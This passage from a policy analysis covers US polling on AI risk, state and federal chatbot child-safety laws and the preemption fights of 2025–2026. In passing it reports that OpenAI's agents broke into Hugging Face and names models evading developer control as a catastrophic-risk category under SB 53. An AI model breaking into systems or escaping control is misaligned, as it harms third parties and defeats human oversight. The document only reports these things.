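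A surprising number of people also tell pollsters that strange disasters are likely. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely each of nine causes was to wipe out humanity. Forty-four percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, compared with 70 percent for nuclear weapons and 25 percent for an alien invasion. Some of the people who say that AI may kill everyone would presumably say the same of other strange disasters.

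The best evidence of a real rise in concern comes from polls that track the same worry over time. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44. The 19-point increase is too large to be explained by sampling error, and the fear, once slightly more common among conservatives, is now more common among liberals. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a poll of September 18–21, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. President Trump had been dismissing warnings about extinction, which may explain some of the split.

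Concern about catastrophe rose, mostly among liberals, but people's general view of AI was already negative and hardly changed. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63 percent held that view in February. In late September, 64 percent told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its March result in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). All the autumn polls followed a burst of alarming news, and the rise in concern about catastrophe could fade as the fears of 2023 did.

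Message tests suggest one reason the summer mattered. In August 2026 the research firm Engagious (2026) tested arguments for AI regulation on groups of voters. The researchers had not expected to need "a real world example of actual harm" to make catastrophic risk plausible. Adding the Hugging Face break-in made "a real difference", though respondents also started talking about *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At the Senate hearing a year earlier, the parents had given senators examples of actual harm that could be understood without comparison to a film.

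Even in September, most people did not want to stop AI development when they could choose to slow it down instead. Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, and 48 percent chose a pause while 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, while 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped. Many of those who chose a pause in Politico's poll might have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

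When polls made people choose between dangers, more of them worried about other harms than about AI acting outside human control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. In July, voters polled by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had leaned towards economic disruption over loss of human control as the greater worry. A forced choice shows priorities that separate ratings hide, but it can also make the less chosen danger look like a minor concern when nearly everyone is worried about both. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

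### Agreement without urgency

People may agree with a policy when a pollster raises it even if the issue has low salience, meaning it is not much on their minds otherwise. In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2 percent who did both.

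Some of these voters may not have meant their answers, and others may see no point in dwelling on the risk. When the Associated Press asked Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, about AI, he brought up *The Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

Concern about AI in general was higher, but it still trailed concern about more familiar problems. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters on March 20–23, 2026, 66 percent were extremely or very concerned about AI, up from 56 percent in 2023. Nine other issues ranked higher, including inflation at 86 percent and healthcare at 81 percent. Fox asked voters to rate their concern about each issue, so they could say they were very concerned about AI even if they rarely thought about it.

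Child safety may have the same weakness. None of these pollsters asked whether chatbots' effect on children was among voters' top two issues, and a parent who strongly supports safety standards for chatbots may still vote on the price of petrol. The strong support in Third Way's poll shows how firmly people hold a view, but not that they will act on it. This is equally true of catastrophic risk. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported just before the midterms that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but opposition alone would not show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

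### What do people think "AI safety" means?

When a poll asks about "risk" or "safety" in general, respondents decide for themselves which dangers that includes. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between February 27 and March 3, 2026, 57 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34 percent thought the opposite (Smith, 2026, *Poll*). Respondents could have been thinking of teenage suicide, lost jobs or extinction. The Washington Times (2026) reported the same result with the word "costs" in place of "risks", which suggests electricity bills at least as readily as extinction.

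None of the pollsters here asked people what they understand by "AI safety". Pew came nearest in February 2026, when it asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. People who think of ChatGPT when they hear "AI" might well take "AI safety" to mean the safety of ChatGPT's users. That is only a guess, since Pew did not ask about safety. Even if it is right, it would not by itself explain why people associate the term with children, since most ChatGPT users are not children.

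Pollsters' labels are little evidence that "AI safety" now means child safety. The advocacy group Demand Progress published its results from September 6–11, 2025, the week before the Senate hearing, under the title "AI Safety Toplines". The first question in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) is about AI developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing its users, and 63 percent of adults thought such dangerous uses possible within a few years. The AI Policy Institute uses "AI safety majority" to mean a majority in favor of regulating advanced AI. Groups that polled on children tended to use "safeguards" and "guardrails", and Third Way used "safety standards" for both subjects.

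The claim that Americans equate AI safety with protecting children is therefore an inference from their priorities. They feel strongly about children, so perhaps they think of children when they hear the phrase. A pollster could easily check this by asking an open question about what "AI safety" means, or by randomly splitting a sample and showing one half a proposal for "AI safety standards" and the other half the same proposal with the danger named. Until someone does, it is unclear which dangers the 86 percent who told Quinnipiac they wanted independent safety standards had in mind.

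## What did lawmakers require of chatbots in the name of safety?

The best-known chatbot laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 dealt with suicide, sex and emotional attachment, and focused mostly on minors. State lawmakers had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), though most bills never become law. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology.

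State attorneys general can sue companies under existing consumer-protection law, and they did not wait for new statutes. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies about children, warning, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They were also worried about vulnerable adults, such as elderly people and people with mental illness, and asked for safety tests, independent audits, recall procedures and clear warnings. Most of this vocabulary comes from consumer products, as it did at the Senate hearing, and neither letter was about catastrophic risk. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

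The main laws and bills stood as follows in late 2026:

- California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, took effect in January 2026. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which amends and extends it.
- New York has required companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol since November 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.
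- The federal GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025 with 19 cosponsors from both parties, is not law. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on April 30, 2026, as Senator Hawley's office announced, and in late June it still awaited a vote of the full Senate.

The GUARD Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January. In November senators hoped to pass some child-protection measures as part of the annual defence bill, but the ones that *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes were about sexual exploitation on online platforms.

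### Reminders and hotlines

SB 243 has a milder version of nearly every duty in the stricter laws. The law firm Skadden (2025) called it the first comprehensive state law specifically on companion chatbots. New York's first law came earlier but was much shorter.

The final text of SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot partly as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This definition depends more on what the product can do than on what its maker intended, so it probably includes ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. It excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants in speakers. Legislators added the exemptions for games and speakers late, and some supporters withdrew partly because of them, according to a legislative analysis. A year later, McQue (2026) reported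 for NPR in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were still trying to keep some key products out of state rules.

The simplest requirement is that operators disclose that a chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must always tell users they know are minors, and must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. The first version of the GUARD Act would have required the disclosure every 30 minutes, for adults too. The Judiciary Committee cut this to one notice at the start of each conversation, but kept a ban on chatbots claiming to be therapists, doctors or other licensed professionals.

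Reminders are cheap, but the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied give some reason to doubt that they do much.

Crisis protocols are more substantial, and they protect adults as well as children. Under SB 243, an operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. As part of the protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. It must also publish the details of the protocol. New York's earlier law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, also requires "reasonable efforts" to detect such thoughts and refer the user to help.

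From July 2027, California operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret. A high figure could mean that a chatbot is good at noticing distress, that it has many desperate users, or that it refers people who aren't in crisis. A referral also doesn't prove that the conversation went well afterwards, since ChatGPT repeatedly suggested a helpline to Adam Raine, who died by suicide.

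Adam's Law goes further for minors. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the operator must alert the parents, and companies can be liable for failing to act. The law also limits how long minors may spend with a chatbot and requires safety plans (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

### What may a chatbot say to a teenager?

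SB 243's limits on sexual content are narrow. For known minors, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. These limits might not cover written erotic role-play, although "sensual" conversations caused the scandal at Meta in August 2025.

The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would make it a crime to offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or describes such conduct to them erotically. It would also create an offence for chatbots that solicit or induce minors to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. The maximum fine would be $250,000 per offence, up from $100,000 in the original bill.

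The same revision removed the offence's protection for vulnerable adults. The original wording covered chatbots that encouraged anyone to commit suicide, but the committee limited it to minors. A company could therefore face the charge if its chatbot urged a 17-year-old to commit suicide, but not if it urged a 19-year-old.

New York's new law regulates a chatbot's manner as well as its subject matter. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez wrote it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. Some are obvious, such as promoting self-harm, producing sexually explicit material, or encouraging a child to keep conversations secret. Others are part of how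 most chatbots talk:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions;
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- presenting outputs as the chatbot's own opinions;
- "flattery or sycophancy";
- asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings;
- using personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session.

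These rules apply to almost any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, whether or not its maker sells it as a companion. They exempt customer service bots, research and efficiency tools that cannot discuss other topics, and businesses' internal systems.

Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called this "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". It may also be the hardest to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a homework helper that tells a 16-year-old "great question" might be engaging in flattery. The attorney general can write more detailed rules and will probably have to.

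The memory rule would forbid what Meta's chatbot did in Common Sense Media's tests, where it brought up suicide plans again in later conversations. But read literally, the rule would also stop a chatbot from being more careful with a teenager because they had talked about suicide the day before, which could work against the law's purpose.

### When nobody knows the user's age

SB 243's special protections for minors apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor. A company that never asks users' ages therefore has fewer duties than one that checks, which gives companies a reason not to ask.

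Adam's Law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). New York similarly allows an operator to offer the twelve features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Operators may accept a user's word that they are a child, but not that they are an adult. They must offer more than one method of age assurance, including at least one that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must also delete the information immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it.

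The GUARD Act is stricter because it would ban minors from AI companions even with their parents' consent. On the day the law took effect, operators would have to freeze every companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Operators could check a passport, a credit card, or age information from a phone's operating system or an app store, but could not simply ask for a date of birth. They would also have to repeat the check periodically.

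The original bill required these age checks for nearly all chatbots. The digital-rights group EFF objected that this could force many companies to collect sensitive identity data, even for customer-service bots and search assistants. The committee partly addressed this objection by requiring checks only for companion chatbots. Adults would still have to give up some privacy to use companion chatbots, and teenagers would still lose access to them.

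How much they would lose depends on what counts as a companion. Under the committee's definition, the chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It must also show lasting affection, respond to a user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona and present itself as a character or sentient being. Character.AI's invented characters clearly qualify. ChatGPT is harder to classify, since Adam Raine's family thought of it as a study tool while he was confiding in it. A court would probably have to decide whether the ban covers ChatGPT, the product in the best-known case.

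### Did lawmakers copy rules that had already failed?

Ambrose thinks legislators are recycling their rules for social media (age verification, content restrictions and bans) and that these did not work the first time. Lawmakers have certainly done some borrowing. Newsom signed Adam's Law together with twelve other bills to protect children online, including one that bars under-16s from social media with "addictive" features such as infinite scroll. LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul presented New York's law as building on an earlier one about addictive feeds.

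Ambrose objects partly on privacy grounds, because checking everyone's age means collecting more information about everyone, and partly because of what children would miss. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that companions can help minors as therapists, tutors or coaches, and that the bill cuts parents out of the decision. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, warned that an earlier version of that state's bill would effectively ban minors from educational and general-purpose tools.

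Supporters dispute the history. Prinstein told senators in 2025 that the country had never acted decisively on social media. If so, it is hard to say that these rules failed. Supporters also argue that protecting children requires some idea of which users are children. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media called age assurance "the linchpin to most regulatory issues when it comes to kids" in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*.

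Despite the rhetoric about "moral panic", Ambrose accepts some of these requirements. The ITIF report says that recent suicides and shootings show a clear need for effective chatbot rules, and it recommends addressing conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts, much as SB 243 does. Instead of universal age checks, Ambrose proposes a "child flag" that would not require anyone to upload a passport. A parent would mark a device as a child's, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block the child from that content.

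A child flag is a form of age assurance, and it differs from a mandatory age check mainly in what happens when a user's age isn't established. Under Ambrose's plan, a teenager whose parents never set the flag, or who uses an old phone, gets the adult product. In New York, an adult who refuses to prove their age gets the child's product. Giving an adult the child's product seems less dangerous than the reverse, at least for chatbots that imitate friends. But the flag is much better for adults' privacy, and a mandatory check could still miss a teenager who borrows a parent's account.

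Neither New York nor California bans minors from chatbots outright, so the objection that such laws cut minors off entirely does not apply. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying that it kept access to useful tools. That support is some evidence that the rules are workable, but it is weaker evidence for small companies, which have less money for age checks and lawyers.

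### Audits and lawsuits

SB 243 lets injured users sue to stop violations and to recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. In July 2025 the bill still required regular third-party audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators later replaced them with self-reporting.

Adam's Law brought back independent audits. Chatbot developers will have to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and let an auditor check whether they comply. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, the audits are annual, and both public prosecutors and harmed children could sue.

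New York's new law leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The GUARD Act relies on the US attorney general for enforcement, although state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop violations. It does not give families a right to sue under it.

Even where families have the right to sue, a company's terms of service may require them to use private arbitration instead. At a Senate hearing in November 2026 about the gaming platform Roblox, the law professor Myriam Gilles said that a right to sue that ends in secret arbitration is "a right in name only", according to Mollenkamp. Hawley and Durbin had just introduced a bill to stop companies from enforcing arbitration agreements made before a minor was harmed online.

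### California's other safety law

Two weeks before signing SB 243, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Both laws concern AI safety but have little else in common.

| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Operators of companion chatbots available in California, whatever their size | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million |
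| What harm triggers a duty | Suicidal thoughts, sexual content for known minors, mistaking the chatbot for a person | Catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| What must be reported | Crisis referrals and protocols, yearly from July 2027 | A published safety framework, and critical safety incidents within 15 days |
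| Who enforces | Injured users, through lawsuits | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 counts a harm as catastrophic only if it happens in certain ways, such as when a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. A suicide like Adam Raine's would not qualify. SB 243, in turn, would not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI has to comply with SB 53 and probably with SB 243 too, while a small company that sells an AI girlfriend would have to comply only with SB 243.

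Other states have laws like SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the same day as the state's new companion law, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

The word "safety" is more prominent in some of these laws than in others. RAISE stands for "Responsible AI Safety and Education", and SB 53 refers to "critical safety incidents". In the operative sections of SB 243, the word appears only in a reference to the state's Health and Safety Code. By the following year, it was more prominent in the child-protection laws. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) gives the title of Adam's Law as "Companion chatbots: children's safety", and New York's law is about "unsafe" features.

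Lawmakers did not present every AI bill as a safety measure. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), a survey of the state's 2026 session, also describes a bill to stop employers from firing people based solely on an automated decision. Legislators called it the "No Robo Bosses Act", though Harris might have called it AI safety in 2023.

Journalists often cover the two kinds of safety law together. The Associated Press reported that Hochul had signed the companion law amid growing warnings about AI's existential risks, though none of the twelve features the law prohibits concerns extinction. Senators tried to keep the subjects separate in the GUARD Act. The committee added a clause that bars the attorney general from using the act to regulate the development, deployment or general operation of AI systems beyond the duties and offences it lists.

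## Why did opponents of other AI rules accept rules for children?

Keeping child safety separate from other AI issues also suited people who wanted fewer AI laws. In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration, some Republicans in Congress and parts of the AI industry pushed for preemption, which would replace state AI laws with one light national standard. The version the House passed in 2025 had no exception for child safety. Supporters later offered to exempt child safety laws, largely because child safety is hard to vote against. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, quotes a state legislative staffer: "Nobody objects to trying to protect children."

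As long as a preemption bill threatened child-safety laws, people who wanted strict laws on frontier models could oppose it alongside bereaved parents. But if the bill spared those laws, the parents might stop fighting it, and supporters of laws like California's SB 53 would have to win the argument without them.

### The 99–1 vote

The House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's 2025 budget bill. Supporters argued that differing state laws would hold American companies back in competition with China. Altman told Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who championed the idea in the Senate, that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Senators later revised the moratorium so that states that kept regulating AI would miss out on subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure.

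A majority of Republican governors signed a letter opposing the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). A group of parents whose children had died as a result of online harms appealed against it separately. Megan Garcia wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

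Marsha Blackburn was the pivotal senator. She had co-written the Kids Online Safety Act and wanted to protect Nashville's musicians from AI imitations of their voices. In the last days of June, she and Cruz worked out a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety, deceptive business practices and the use of people's voices and likenesses.

These exceptions were weaker than they sounded. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explained that even an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law written specifically for chatbots burdens AI almost by definition, so a company could have challenged a law like SB 243 on that ground. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

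Blackburn signalled support on Sunday but backed out late on Monday, saying the provision could let technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote*. She, Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey then proposed deleting the moratorium altogether, as Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 before dawn on July 1. Cruz voted for deletion too. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, voted against it.

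The moratorium came closer to surviving than the lopsided vote suggests. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who welcomed its defeat, said that hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, senators who liked it had little reason to vote for it, so the 99 votes against it are poor evidence of how many senators cared about children.

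Blackburn's change of mind is better evidence. In her floor speech she praised the states for "protecting children in the virtual space", but she also talked about entertainers, podcasters and authors. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, thanked her for defending states' rights. So child safety was one argument among several, though unusually convenient because Senate Democrats, Garcia and Blackburn, a Tennessee conservative, could all make it.

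The carve-out also nearly worked. Exceptions for children and musicians won over the moratorium's most important Republican critic for about a day, even though many other state AI laws would still have been at risk.

### The exception in Section 8

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, against state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Tech Policy Press called the order's promise to protect children "a political concession" after two attempts to override state laws had failed in Congress. A draft that leaked in November had no list of exemptions, according to Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy at Stanford.

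The final text, published in the Federal Register (2025), directs two presidential advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state AI laws. Section 8(b) forbids them to propose overriding "otherwise lawful" state laws on "child safety protections". The same limit applies to state laws on data centres, on states' own use of AI, and on other topics to be decided later.

That limit applies only to the advice to Congress. The order's other measures against state laws have no exception for children:

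- Section 3 creates a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws.
- Section 4 tells the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that make models alter "truthful outputs" or that may force companies to disclose information unconstitutionally.
- Section 5 makes states on that list ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- Section 6 starts a process that could produce a federal disclosure standard for AI models, overriding conflicting state ones.

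For this reason, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation told supporters in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* that the story of a child-safety exception was "not the full truth". The group asked them to write to the attorney general and the commerce secretary.

Pfefferkorn read the text the same way but still expected officials to leave child-safety laws alone. She pointed out that state laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material mostly punish the people who make it, so they place little burden on AI companies, and that suing a state over such a law would look terrible. She thought even a state law that stopped chatbots from telling minors how to make a noose was unlikely to draw a challenge, though it would technically alter a truthful output.

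She also thought the government lacked the staff to challenge every state AI law. Dozens of states had laws on AI and child abuse images, but far fewer had broad AI laws like those of Colorado and California, so she expected officials to challenge the broad laws first. If she was right, the carve-out would put SB 53 at greater risk by freeing government lawyers to challenge it. SB 53 is mostly about disclosure, which the order singles out twice.

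But not all of the administration's allies were thinking of frontier models. The order describes only one state law, Colorado's act against "algorithmic discrimination". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, wanted federal law to distinguish "protections, such as child safety and transparency" from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". A law that makes companies publish their safety plans could count as one of those protections.

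### A narrower promise in March

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which the administration sent to Congress on March 20, 2026, begins with protections for children. It asks Congress to require age assurance, which a parent's statement might satisfy, and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also asks Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" and ambiguous standards about what content is allowed.

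The carve-out had narrowed. The December order protected state AI laws "relating to" child safety, whereas the March framework protects "generally applicable" laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A generally applicable law covers everyone, whatever technology they use. SB 243 and New York's companion law apply only to chatbots, so they might not qualify. Their supporters could cite another passage, which would preserve "particular laws to protect children", but it also appears under the heading of general laws.

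The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that some child-safety advocates wanted more than the framework offered. The framework was worse for supporters of frontier-model laws, because it would bar states from regulating AI development. In return, it only called for national security agencies to understand frontier models and plan for any concerns, and it opposed a new federal regulator.

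### A bill with nothing for children

The next major proposal, the Great American AI Act, reversed the priorities. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors to check how they handle catastrophic risk. In exchange, for three years it would override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

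This scheme sorts laws by whether they deal with a model before or after its release, and has no separate category for child safety. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, states that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would be "federalized", while states could keep laws on how companies offer and use AI products. Families could still bring product liability claims.

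Chatbot laws may not survive federal preemption. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* suggests that a law about offering chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than one that requires changes to training or testing. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that courts would probably look at what a law does in practice. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may regulate. New York's rule against chatbots flattering minors might similarly work as a command to retrain a model.

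Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override the part of a Texas law that forbids developing an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. Idaho's chatbot law might or might not survive.

Groups concerned with powerful AI objected at once, and some cited child safety. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he opposed preemption, partly because states had done "far more" on "child safety and consumer protections", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state.

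The House draft bill had three sponsors from each party but drew opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

Bullock, who calls himself "an AI safety guy" and works on catastrophic risk, liked the bill's federal rules better than any others yet proposed, but thought the bill as written would do more harm than good. Part of his argument was that it made no tactical sense to threaten laws with "politically potent constituencies", such as child-safety laws aimed at developers, in a bill that offered those constituencies nothing. He expected child-safety advocates and most of the AI safety community to support the bill or stay neutral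 if it clearly overrode only the three state frontier laws.

That is a prediction that a clean carve-out would break up the coalition. It would not necessarily be a defeat for people worried about catastrophe, since federal rules would replace the state ones. The March framework would have been much worse for them because it offered no such rules.

The fear that carve-outs will leave frontier laws defenceless is mostly untested. Congress had not enacted any of these carve-outs when Bullock wrote in July 2026, and some child-safety groups kept objecting because they did not trust the ones on offer. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 months after the December order, so the order did not deter every state from regulating frontier models. There was also a new argument specifically for frontier laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026,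 moved her to support a federal bill.

### What OpenAI opposed and what it accepted

AI companies faced lawsuits and an FTC inquiry over teenagers' use of chatbots well before they faced strict chatbot laws. In September 2025 OpenAI and Meta announced changes to how their chatbots respond to teenagers in distress, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. OpenAI also added parental controls to ChatGPT and began work on age prediction, which uses a person's activity on ChatGPT to estimate whether they are under 18.

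At the same time, the industry was fighting AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed that October. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists were among its opponents. The industry said the bill was too broad and would take away useful tools, such as AI tutors and programs that could spot early signs of dyslexia. OpenAI praised the milder SB 243, which Steyer called "basically a Nothing Burger", according to WIND-AM's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*.

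Less than a day after the veto, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for "verified adults". *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), from the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, presents this as proof that AI companies put profits before children's lives. Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. The announcement also shows that age checks have a commercial use, because a company that can identify minors can relax its rules for everyone else.

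Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, planned to ask California voters to approve new restrictions in November 2026. OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely restated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Under both measures, whichever got more votes would prevail, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one.

On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their California ballot proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which they advertised as the country's strongest "youth AI safety" measure. It would have required age assurance, banned advertising aimed at children and restricted chatbots that encourage emotional dependence or simulate romance, according to their joint announcement (Common Sense Media, 2026). Independent auditors would also have reported risks to minors to the state attorney general, according to Ballotpedia News' *OpenAI and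 Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. Only three months earlier, in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media had blamed the veto of children's AI safety legislation on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which two other advocacy groups warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. They said its definition of harm to children, "severe harms", left out emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. John Bennett, who directs one of the groups, complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone. He also suspected that OpenAI wanted rules that were hard to change, because legislators would need a two-thirds majority to amend a voter-approved measure. Steyer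 presented the deal as strategy, and said he would use any political tool that got children most of what he wanted for them.

By late March, Common Sense Media was backing a bill in the California legislature, according to its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). California eventually enacted Adam's Law, which Bauer-Kahan co-authored. OpenAI supported the bill and told Newsom in a letter that it "appropriately recognizes that AI is not social media". OpenAI also liked that the bill preserved "responsible uses of memory", which New York's law for minors sharply limits.

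Three days before passing the bill, legislators narrowed families' right to sue, Gizmodo reported, citing Politico. Altman had reportedly contacted Newsom about the bill. It is unclear whether this was related to the change, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week.

### Sincere or strategic?

OpenAI may have been sincere in supporting rules for children. It changed ChatGPT before any law like Adam's Law applied, and then supported Adam's Law. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have stopped at SB 243. But lawsuits also gave OpenAI a financial reason to change ChatGPT, so the changes do not show its motives.

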